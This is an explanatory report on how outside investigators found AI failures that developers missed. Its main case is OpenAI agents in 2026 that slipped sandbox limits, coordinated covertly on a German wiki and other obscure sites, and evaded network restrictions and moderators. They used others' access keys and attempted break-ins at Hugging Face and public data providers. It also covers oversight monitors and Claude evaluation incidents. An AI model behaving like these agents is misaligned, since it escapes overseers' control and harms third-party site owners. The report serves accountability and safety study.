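# Small independent investigators and the AI failures that developers miss

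## Who are the independent investigators, and how do they differ from a developer's own testers?

In September 2026, four researchers announced in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts on public websites, most of them on a half-forgotten German wiki, to help one another through a timed test. The agents apparently belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

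An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can download files, run programs and fill in forms, so its mistakes can affect other people's computers. During testing, the model's developer (the company or body that builds and runs it) therefore usually keeps the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to stop its actions from reaching the outside world. The four researchers were independent investigators, people who examine an AI system without working for its developer or taking direction from it.

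### How a developer looks for failures

Before release, a developer runs evaluations, which are planned tests of what a system can do or how it behaves. ExploitGym, for example, measures whether an agent can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI switches off its usual safeguards for this test to find out the most the model can do, so containment depends heavily on the sandbox. The sandbox failed in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. They found flaws in that server, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

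Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. For its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had testers inside and outside the company try jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. OpenAI also retried jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and ran automated attackers against the model.

Monitoring covers a system while it is working. Some of it is ordinary network security, such as an alarm when a program starts probing other machines, but some methods are newer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a classifier that watches for agents trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI also monitors the chain of thought, the running text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.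 But the company says it had focused this monitoring on its internal coding agents and much less on research workloads, where the July break-out happened.

Finally, a developer can go back through its logs. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had got into the systems of real organisations. The search began on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Deciding what the logs meant took longer. In July the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the test instructions had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. In a September follow-up, Anthropic called the model's actions misaligned, though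 narrow in scope. The model still attacked when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real.

All this work draws on material that only the developer holds, and the developer also picks the tests, marks them and decides what to publish. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Developers accept some of this criticism. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for inviting outsiders in.

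### Degrees of independence

Outside investigators vary considerably in how much they depend on the developer. Readers can gauge that dependence by asking who chooses the question, who grants access and who may publish.

Evaluators whom a developer invites under contract have the most access but the least freedom. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, treats outside assessments as a complement to internal teams' work, useful for confirming those teams' claims. OpenAI lets outside teams use their own methods in some open-ended testing, but its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. The contract excerpts it has published require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

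OpenAI, for example, brought in two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. A volunteer searching the web could not have obtained this material. But OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again had influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting.

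OpenAI's window opened on 26 June, but the agents' activity on the German wiki had almost stopped on 22 June, so the outsiders with the best access that summer were looking at a later period. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR must consider how hard they can press, since their access "is entirely at OpenAI's discretion".

Government institutes answer to a state and can choose their own questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, to build common methods for measuring advanced AI, which is a different job from investigating incidents. Institutes also need developers' cooperation to test models that are not yet public, and OpenAI lists its work with the American and British institutes among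 its outside collaborations. Institutes publish with some restraint. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, relays its Canadian counterpart's advice that evaluators should state their aims and methods openly but withhold material such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards. Governments may also keep what they know to themselves. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report on the wiki but would not say when.

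University researchers usually choose their own questions and publish without asking a company. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sahil and colleagues red-teamed agents in a live laboratory environment, giving them email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. Academics with such a test bed do not need a developer's logs, but they learn only about the agents in their laboratory, which may behave differently from the unreleased agents a developer is running at the same time.

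Some nonprofits and newsrooms work without any arrangement with a developer. A team led from the nonprofit Transluce searched the public records of urlquery.net, a web security service that scans web addresses on request, and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents. The team needed no access from a developer. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, date the earliest firm signs of this activity to March 2026, at least two months before the incidents already known. An investigator's freedom depends less on its legal form, since METR is also a nonprofit, than on whether it relies on access on the developer's terms. Newsrooms can add accounts from insiders, which web records rarely contain. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks.

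Volunteer investigators have the most freedom but can see the least. Within hours of the Reuters story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and stock phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a Discord group whose members say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of the finds consist of a handful of posts and that much of the material still lacks independent confirmation.

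### The steps of an open-source investigation

The volunteers, the Transluce team and the wiki report all used open-source investigation, which means finding and verifying facts from material that anyone can obtain, such as web pages, images, logs and registers. The term is unrelated to open-source software.

An investigation starts with a guess about where traces would be if the suspicion were true. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the wiki researchers wondered which kinds of website let a visitor write something just by requesting a page, and had an AI model list candidates. Wiedermann-Möller instead started with known phrases and did not know where to look for them.

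Investigators should then collect the whole record, including times, account names and deletions, because they cannot know at this stage which detail will matter. They should save it quickly, since web pages disappear. The German wiki's moderators were already deleting the agents' pages, and the site's software kept old versions only of edits above 64 characters, so some short ones are permanently lost. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history where they could, removed personal information and published their own copy.

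Verification means checking a finding against a second source that does not derive from the first. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Working from its own records, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and come across the name of OpenAI's server. Neither company could have made the match alone. Investigators on the open web seldom get such clear confirmation.

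Many independent investigators get stuck on attribution, which means establishing which company's system produced an observed action. Roughly half of the accounts on the wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence because anyone can choose such a name. Stronger evidence is that internet addresses linked to OpenAI visited the site and the agents' activity stopped soon afterwards, though this is still circumstantial. Cable and colleagues sort their evidence into higher and moderate confidence. They link only some of the activity to OpenAI, based on its resemblance to agents that others had already attributed to the company, so their conclusion depends on the earlier attribution being right. Swarmchasers have not been able to trace most of their sites to any company, because they can read the posts but cannot see who was running the agents.

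The last step is to publish the evidence along with the conclusion. Both the wiki researchers and the Transluce team made their data downloadable. This lets anyone check it for errors. It also extends the search, and the wiki researchers have since added ten more websites to their report.

### Three meanings of "missed"

When people say that a developer missed a failure, they may mean any of three things, and an outsider contributes something different in each.

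A failure is unseen if the developer had no signal of it. Anthropic's three incidents are an example, because nobody at the company noticed them until the July review, though the earliest dated from April. The transcripts had been on file the whole time, so calling these incidents unseen assumes that an unread log is not a signal. An outsider who finds an unseen failure lets the developer know that it happened.

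In a misread failure, the developer has warning signals but does not recognise or connect them. On 27 June a security tool at OpenAI raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alarm on 5 July, the company took the server offline, but cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI says the message board's significance was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alarms as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. In such cases, an outsider can help by taking a fresh look at facts the developer already has.

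A withheld failure is one that the developer knew about but did not make public, even if it told a regulator in confidence. On present evidence, the German wiki is an example, based on visits from OpenAI's addresses and accounts from unnamed OpenAI employees. Those employees also said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, did not say when it had learned of the wiki, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. An outside investigator makes a withheld failure public, but may not tell the developer anything new.

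The later cases fall under these three headings, though the evidence for placing them is sometimes limited. We know that nobody at Anthropic had noticed, and that OpenAI's responders misjudged an alarm, only because the two companies said so. A case can also move between headings. The agents first successfully edited the German wiki on 24 May, and the first visit from an address linked to OpenAI came on 21 June, so the failure may well have been unseen for those four weeks.

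## How did outsiders find OpenAI's agents on a German wiki?

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. Over the past decade, people had edited it about 20 times. Between late May and early July 2026, AI agents edited it roughly 17,000 times.

The agents were taking a timed test in which they had to find answers on the web to sets of questions, usually five per set. Many questions concerned public statistics, such as construction wages or the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. In one example from collusion.wiki, an agent believed it had almost 16 minutes for the first question. It then had to wait about 43 minutes, during which it could search and run experiments but did not know the next question, so notes from an agent that had already seen the later questions were useful. OpenAI had intended the agents to read the web without writing to it, but they got around that restriction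 and others. The researchers could not tell whether the test was part of training a model or evaluating one.

### Six weeks on the wiki

The earliest attempt the researchers found to edit a public wiki was on 11 May, on a different site called publictestwiki.com. The agents first successfully edited DseWiki on 24 May, and for the next three weeks they mostly posted lists of links useful for their questions. Willison (2026) dates the first clean-up by a human moderator to 2 June in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

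On 16 June the number of edits rose sharply. The agents made about 13,000 over the following week, roughly three-quarters of the wiki's total, and began to write to one another and pool their answers. They also reacted to the moderator. On 19 June an agent posted that pages seemed to be disappearing in alphabetical order, and created a backup page whose name started with ZZZ so that it would last longer. The next day an agent shared a way around one of OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked.

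The agents had been editing the wiki on most days for a month when someone using an internet address linked to OpenAI first visited it on 21 June. The agents stopped editing the next day, and the only later edits were a short burst on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic. Visits from addresses linked to the company continued, with 33 addresses used on 26 June alone.

For the next two months, nothing about the wiki became public. OpenAI and METR did not explicitly mention it in their final reports on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August. Both OpenAI and the wiki researchers regard the two episodes as unrelated, which makes the omission easier to defend. The researchers came across the wiki in late August and published their findings on 4 September.

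News reports gave different totals for the agents' posts. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story that broke the news, reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported roughly 17,000 there. The researchers counted about 18,000, including posts on other sites such as PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org. These numbers are compatible, since Reuters gave only a lower bound and the researchers counted more sites.

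Some later accounts don't make this distinction. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) placed all 18,000 messages on DseWiki, and US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about nearly 20,000 posts on the German site. The true total is probably somewhat above 18,000, because some short posts could not be recovered after the moderator deleted them. The number of agents is much less certain. The posts carry more than 3,700 names, but an agent could have used several names or shared one with other agents.

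### Guessing where agents would write

Sydney Von Arx is the chief executive of Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit also known as the Nightingale Collective. Von Arx wrote the report with Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader who became an AI researcher; Spencer Kitts; and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the widely read forecast AI 2027. They thanked five other people for help, one of them for translation and advice.

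After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, the researchers began to wonder whether other agents had left traces on the open internet. They started searching and had found the wiki by the end of August, less than six weeks later.

The researchers tried several methods. In the one that Willison describes, quoting the report's appendix, they asked Kimi K3, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for likely kinds of website, and its list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They then used a script to question Kimi further about each category. When they asked for the best-known examples, Kimi listed UseModWiki, a wiki program from the early 2000s, second among the wikis. DseWiki appears to run on that program or a close relative.

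Kimi had no information about the agents, but it narrowed the search to old websites with public edit histories, which a small team could read through. A language model may be particularly good at this kind of guess, since the agents would have drawn on much the same public knowledge about old software. It is still unclear why the agents chose DseWiki in particular. Willison raises the possibility that training reinforced the choice, so that later agents went there from the start.

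The researchers were also lucky that DseWiki keeps most of the deleted pages in its edit history and publishes the internet address of everyone who visits, including people who only read. Most websites keep such logs private, but on DseWiki anyone could see where the agents' edits came from and who had viewed them.

### Whose agents were they?

The researchers had to establish that AI agents had written the posts, and then that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

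The outsiders had good evidence that the edits came from AI agents. The edits appeared faster than people could have made them, and the editors signed their messages and referred to one another as agents. They also focused intensely on the kind of technical question that AI companies use to train and test models. This focus suggests that a developer was running the agents, since few others would have reason to put thousands of them through the same timed test, but it does not show which developer.

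The account names that refer to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26", are by themselves only weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. But a hoaxer would have had to keep up the pretence for weeks, over thousands of posts, on a website with almost no readers.

The cloud addresses are weak further evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out computing power. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies, so the addresses don't rule out another developer.

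The visits are the strongest evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. According to SiliconANGLE, the visits came from addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, and the visitors browsed the site as a person would. The agents stopped the next day, which is hard to explain if they were somebody else's and OpenAI staff had only come to look after hearing that they were using the company's name. The moderator's deletions don't explain it well either, because they had been going on for nearly three weeks and the agents had responded by making backups.

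Later work by Cable and colleagues at Transluce makes it still less likely that something on the wiki stopped the agents. The team found similar requests on urlquery.net, a web-scanning service, and these fell sharply on the same day as the wiki edits did. A wiki moderator could not have caused the drop on urlquery.net. Whoever was running the agents had probably shut them down or cut off their access.

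The investigators acknowledged that they had the agents' posts but not the chain of thought, which only OpenAI holds, and they presented their account as a best guess. TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson would not say whether the agents were the company's. A day after publication, OpenAI confirmed that they were by calling them "our agents". Without that confirmation, the attribution would have depended heavily on visitor logs that most websites do not publish.

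The confirmation did not cover every detail in the press. The posts point to ordinary web research, although Ars Technica thought the agents were probably taking a test of their hacking abilities. The difference matters because people have often excused misconduct by AI agents as a by-product of cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask the agents to attack computer systems. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter that the wiki findings suggested the problem may not be confined to such tests.

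### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI first said it could not comment meaningfully on a report it had not been able to review. Its spokesperson said both Reuters and the researchers had turned down its request for a copy. The spokesperson added that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it.

The researchers had found efforts to tamper with the wiki itself. OpenAI did object to Olejnik's description of these as a hacking attempt, citing its own analysis of the material. A few days later, Satter and Seetharaman gave some support to the company's view of the message boards in general, writing in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. But this milder description became harder to apply to the agents as a whole after Transluce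 linked the same swarm to attempts to break into two public data providers.

A second dispute concerned legal advice. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity more closely, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI replied that claims that its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident" were false. Willison considered this denial specific and quite narrow. Both accounts could be literally true if the lawyers did not object to an inquiry into the wiki but opposed a wider one. The denial also does not cover any advice against going public.

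On 5 September OpenAI gave a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning a model's failure to follow human intentions, as a research question and reported it in research publications. It said it had handled the Hugging Face attack under its security incident procedure because the attack damaged the security of OpenAI and others, and had disclosed it publicly the day after it began working with Hugging Face. It had treated the wiki incident as a research matter because it was similar to misalignment the company had already described. OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and promised that a framework for reporting such incidents would follow within weeks.

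On this account, whether the public heard about an incident depended on which of two categories OpenAI had placed it in. The wiki incident fitted neither well. Nobody had stolen anything, but the agents had used other people's property, and DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up after them. On 9 September, Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not contacted him. Four days earlier, the company had said it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways.

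Larsen thought OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately, and told Axios that it should report future incidents faster and in much more detail. OpenAI has since written more broadly about harm to outsiders. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* (2026), a public record of the wiki case, lists a post about Hugging Face and "other third-party impacts from misaligned models" as the company's response.

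### What OpenAI knew

TechCrunch's headline said that the agents had reached the internet without OpenAI's knowledge. This seems right for their first four weeks on DseWiki, as the first sign that anyone at the company had seen the wiki is a visit on 21 June. But several pieces of evidence suggest that OpenAI knew about the agents for much of the 75 days between that visit and publication.

The visits show that people at OpenAI were reading the wiki in June, but not how senior they were or what they made of it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. "Weeks ago" could as easily mean August as June. Staff may have shut the agents down in June as a routine matter, and executives may have heard about it only later.

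OpenAI's own statement is stronger evidence than either of these. The company wrote that it had not disclosed the incident because it had "considered the wiki incident to be an instance of misalignment" similar to ones it had shared. It could only have had that reason if it already knew what had happened. OpenAI did not say in the statement when it found out.

Letters from Congress just before publication provide further evidence. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI how many times its models had accessed the internet without authorisation from training or evaluation environments. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) complained that the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" only in a footnote, without describing or counting them. The dates fit the wiki, but also the agents that first broke through OpenAI's internet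 boundary on 26 May, so the footnote does not prove that OpenAI meant the wiki. The exchange does show that OpenAI was asked directly about this kind of event and chose to say very little.

OpenAI told at least one regulator about the incident. Nolan explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe ones within two days. If the wiki incident counted as serious and OpenAI learned of it on 21 June, the report would have been due by 6 July. The European Commission has not said when it received the report. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover it.

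The evidence therefore supports calling the wiki a withheld failure after its first four weeks. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the incident. Its explanation implies that it had only misjudged how much the incident mattered to outsiders. That may be true, but the label does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

Willison found the idea of a cover-up baffling, since the evidence was on public websites. That is a fair objection to any theory of careful concealment. But about two months after the agents stopped, apparently nobody outside OpenAI had connected the evidence with the company.

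### The search spreads

The Nightingale researchers had to guess what kind of site agents might use. Once they published their data, anyone could download it and look for the same names and phrases elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller of the Swarmchasers group did so within hours. Wiedermann-Möller told Axios that the wiki might be "like one island" and that there could be others to find.

By 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman had reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Three had posted their results on social media and three had shared them privately. Many had matched strings of text on DseWiki with identical strings left on other sites around the same time. Others had matched usernames, or looked for the same obscure questions about Iowa's cancer rates. Some could trace posts to Azure addresses. A long string of apparently meaningless characters is unlikely to turn up in two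 places by chance, so an exact match is fairly strong evidence. It is weaker if the matching post appeared after 4 September, because anyone could then have copied the text from the published data.

The investigators' counts differed. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found traces on at least 10 sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 that nobody had previously disclosed, and Von Arx's group had credible finds from 23. Reuters could not verify each claim, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above 10, and most identified the same core of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Because the searches all followed the wiki report and many used its data, this agreement is weaker evidence than six independent discoveries would be, but it does suggest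 that different people using the method get similar results.

Many of the sites were as obscure as DseWiki. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a high school teacher's chemistry wiki on which the agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, investigators found more than 100 messages about a single task on cancer statistics in Iowa. The agents also left traces on two Polish technology workers' personal websites and on wikis about games. Small, neglected sites like these are unlikely to have staff who would notice an odd visitor, let alone trace it to an AI company.

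Some of the new finds were more serious than stray messages. DeGraff found that agents had used other people's access keys to take figures from an FBI crime-statistics site. The researchers said that the figures were meant for the public and that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. DeGraff also linked agents to Vanderbilt through a public statistics page, which recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news address. One user's access key was visible on the same page. Slade Byrd told Nolan that the new evidence pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the original report.

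OpenAI did not tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used or why it had kept quiet about them. It said a broader review was under way and had so far found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face incident in severity or scale, which does not rule out many smaller incidents. On the same day, Senator Blumenthal asked the company to provide, by 24 September, a list of every website its agents had used to coordinate and an explanation of how it had failed to notice thousands of posts over several weeks.

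### Earlier traces

The Transluce findings, published on 23 September, showed earlier activity. The earliest firm case in the urlquery.net records dates from 6 March, when an agent tried to fetch Thai drug-enforcement statistics and used more elaborate methods as each attempt failed. From mid-April the records contain thousands of requests that use the same technique, many of them to data sources that the wiki agents also targeted. Cable and colleagues also found simpler attempts, from November 2025, to collect theme park and Thai government data, but they are less sure that the same agents made them.

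The team thinks the agents may have learned this behaviour over one or more training runs, because the attempts became more inventive between November and June. It says the evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Public records are not enough to tell whether one model was changing or several models were using the same service. Similar activity continued until at least 16 September, nearly two weeks after the wiki report. If those agents were also OpenAI's, neither the June shutdown nor the publicity had stopped the behaviour completely.

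In May and June, after normal requests failed, agents doing ordinary research also tried to break into three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the DseWiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing match. They could not make the same direct link for New Mexico.

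These discoveries overlap with a hack that was already public by then, involving RubyGems, the library from which programmers download Ruby code packages. The Transluce timeline dates the hack from 5 May to 18 June, which covers most of the agents' time on DseWiki. But overlapping dates are weak evidence of a common source, and the Transluce team directly ties only the Data USA and Australian attempts to the wiki agents.

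The outside evidence probably understated what happened in the Australian case. Cable and colleagues saw only a few attempts on the health institute and no sign that any had succeeded, though they warned that the public records were incomplete. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, probably including the one in the Transluce report. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

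## What have open-source investigators found outside AI?

The researchers who found the wiki had some luck, so their success alone is weak evidence of how reliable their methods are. Investigators outside AI have used similar methods for more than a decade, and governments, companies and courts have had time to check some of the results. Four of the best-known cases come from two groups. Bellingcat works mainly from public material such as photographs, maps and social media posts. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, examines phones that governments may have hacked.

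The US Air Force and Apple apparently did not know about the failures that these groups found. The other two cases concern a Russian missile launcher and two poisoning suspects. If the findings are right, Russian officials knew the facts in both cases and hid them, and Western investigators may have known much that they could not or would not publish.

### Nuclear secrets on flashcards

The United States keeps nuclear weapons at air bases in Europe, but the governments concerned neither confirm nor deny where. Foeke Postma, a Bellingcat investigator, looked for them in public sources. In VICE News' *The US Soldiers Leaking Nuclear Secrets*, Postma describes starting with the Wikipedia article on Volkel, a Dutch air base, to learn the terms people there would use. These included PAS, for the protective shelters that house the aircraft, and WS3, for the system of bomb vaults beneath the shelters.

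Postma typed these terms into Google with the names of the bases and almost immediately reached Chegg, Quizlet and Cram, websites where students make flashcards. Soldiers guarding the weapons had to memorise long security procedures, and some had made flashcards to do so, apparently without realising that the apps made cards public by default. Bellingcat's *US Soldiers Expose Nuclear Weapons Secrets Via Flashcard Apps* (2021) describes cards from all six European bases that reportedly store the weapons. The cards, some of which had been online since 2013, gave the positions of cameras, the frequency of patrols and the secret words guards could use to signal that they were under threat. One set of 70 cards, titled "Study!" according to Courthouse News, identified the exact shelters at Volkel that held weapons.

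Anyone could have invented the flashcards, so Postma checked who had written them. Some soldiers had used their real names, which matched those of serving personnel. Postma also found a 2013 Facebook photograph of a squadron posing with what looked like a dummy nuclear bomb. The picture looked American, but Postma noticed a tiny Dutch flag on a car. A leaked map then helped place the squadron in front of shelter 532 at Volkel, and the same shelter number appeared on the flashcards.

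Bellingcat asked NATO and the US military for comment before publishing, and the cards it described then disappeared from the study sites. The Dutch defence ministry confirmed that nobody should have taken the photograph, let alone published it. The US Air Force did not dispute that the cards were real and said it was investigating whether the information was suitable for sharing. According to the news agency APA, the Pentagon's spokesman insisted that all US weapons were safe. Motherboard, a technology news site, found that at least two of about 50 card sets were still readable in a web archive.

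This was probably an unseen failure. The Air Force said it knew that service members studied with flashcard apps, but it was not aware of any official assessment of the practice. One investigator and an editor, with no special access, had found what a military with a large security budget had apparently overlooked for up to eight years. In April 2026, Bellingcat's *‘Snoopy’, ‘Adolf’ and ‘Password’* reported another case, in which almost 800 Hungarian government email addresses were circulating online with their passwords.

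### An exploit on an activist's phone

Citizen Lab's discovery took more technical skill and depended on a victim's help. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments spyware called Pegasus. To install it, NSO needs an exploit, which is data or code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The most valuable exploits are "zero-click", meaning the target doesn't have to open anything, and use a "zero-day" flaw, which the software's maker has not yet fixed.

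In August 2021 Citizen Lab announced that a zero-click exploit, which it called FORCEDENTRY, had been used against iPhones since at least February. The Record's *Bahraini activists targeted with new iOS zero-click exploit* describes the first known victims. The exploit got past BlastDoor, a defence Apple had added about eight months earlier to stop this kind of attack, and SecurityWeek (2021) noted that Apple had not yet confirmed it.

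In March, Citizen Lab researchers examined a Saudi activist's phone, concluded that Pegasus had infected it, and obtained a backup. When they re-examined the backup months later, they noticed the crucial files, 31 of them, all labelled as GIF images. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) explain in *FORCEDENTRY* that 27 were copies of a single Photoshop file, each of which had crashed a program on the phone, and the other four were PDFs. The formats matched two kinds of crash that the team had seen on another hacked phone.

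Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September. Six days later Apple confirmed the flaw, an arithmetic error in the software that displays images, and released a fix for iPhones, Macs and Apple Watches. This is about as good a confirmation as an outside investigator can get, but it does not show who had been exploiting the flaw.

Marczak and colleagues attributed the spyware to NSO because of a bug and a reused process name. To hide its traces, the spyware deleted the name of its process from a database on the phone, but it left behind other entries that referred to the process. The researchers had seen this bug only in Pegasus. The spyware also used the process name "setframed", which had appeared in a 2020 Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist. Citizen Lab had never published that name, so an imitator could not have copied it from the group's reports.

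Apple had the source code and far more engineers than Citizen Lab, but it apparently lacked a copy of the exploit. Citizen Lab could get one because activists trusted it with their phones. The investigation was independent of Apple but not strictly open-source, since the public cannot obtain an activist's backup. *BLASTPASS* (2023) describes how Citizen Lab found another NSO exploit the same way, while checking the phone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation based in Washington. Apple again issued an update.

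### The launcher that shot down flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Less than four months later, Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014), by six named investigators, traced a Buk mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade in Kursk.

The team first worked out where the launcher had been that day. It matched buildings and roads in photographs and videos to maps, and used shadows to estimate the time. A phone number on the truck that carried the launcher led the magazine Paris Match to the truck's owner, who said that separatists had stolen the truck and that it was the only one of its kind in the region. The team identified six sightings over 17 and 18 July. The launcher travelled east from Donetsk to Snizhne, where it came off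 the truck about three hours before the crash. It later appeared in separatist-held Luhansk with at least one of its four missiles missing.

Several residents had posted about the convoy before the crash. Their posts are particularly good evidence because nobody yet had a reason to invent a missile launcher to blame the separatists for an attack on an airliner. Russia's defence ministry argued that the Luhansk video was filmed in a town under Ukrainian control, citing an address on a billboard. Bellingcat located the scene in Luhansk and published a resident's photograph of the same billboard.

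Next the team had to find out where the launcher came from. It collected 16 videos that people in Russia had taken of a military convoy heading from Kursk towards the Ukrainian border between 23 and 25 June. Soldiers of the 53rd Brigade had posted pictures of vehicles with the same number plates as vehicles in the convoy. Eight of the videos showed a launcher that the team called "3x2" because the middle digit of its number was worn. Its painted markings were in the same positions as those on the launcher that Paris Match had photographed in Donetsk, and it had a similar pattern of dents along the side skirt, the panel above its tracks. The team compared other launchers from Russia and Ukraine and found none that matched as well.

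One stretch of the skirt did not match. The investigators reasoned that an outward dent would look different in the Donetsk photograph, which showed the launcher at an angle. They found an outward dent in the right place in two of the convoy videos. This was a fair test because the videos could have shown an undamaged skirt.

An official inquiry reached the same conclusion in May 2018, three and a half years after Bellingcat. The Joint Investigation Team (JIT) had investigators from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine, and dozens of people worked on the case every day. Westerbeke, Paulissen and Hurst (2018), who presented the JIT's findings, acknowledged that Bellingcat had reached this conclusion first. The JIT had built its own "fingerprint" of the launcher and compared it with images of the June convoy. Both groups probably used many of the same pictures, so their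 agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data, although the JIT also had witnesses.

It is hard to say how far ahead Bellingcat was. In its report, Bellingcat credited the finding to material "overlooked by other organisations", but an outsider cannot easily tell whether prosecutors have overlooked a photograph or are saving it for a trial. By September 2016 the JIT had publicly said that the launcher came from Russia and was taken back there, but it did not name the brigade for another 20 months. Westerbeke said that telling suspects how much the team knew might damage the case. He and his colleagues also pointed out that evidence fit for court takes a long time to collect and validate.

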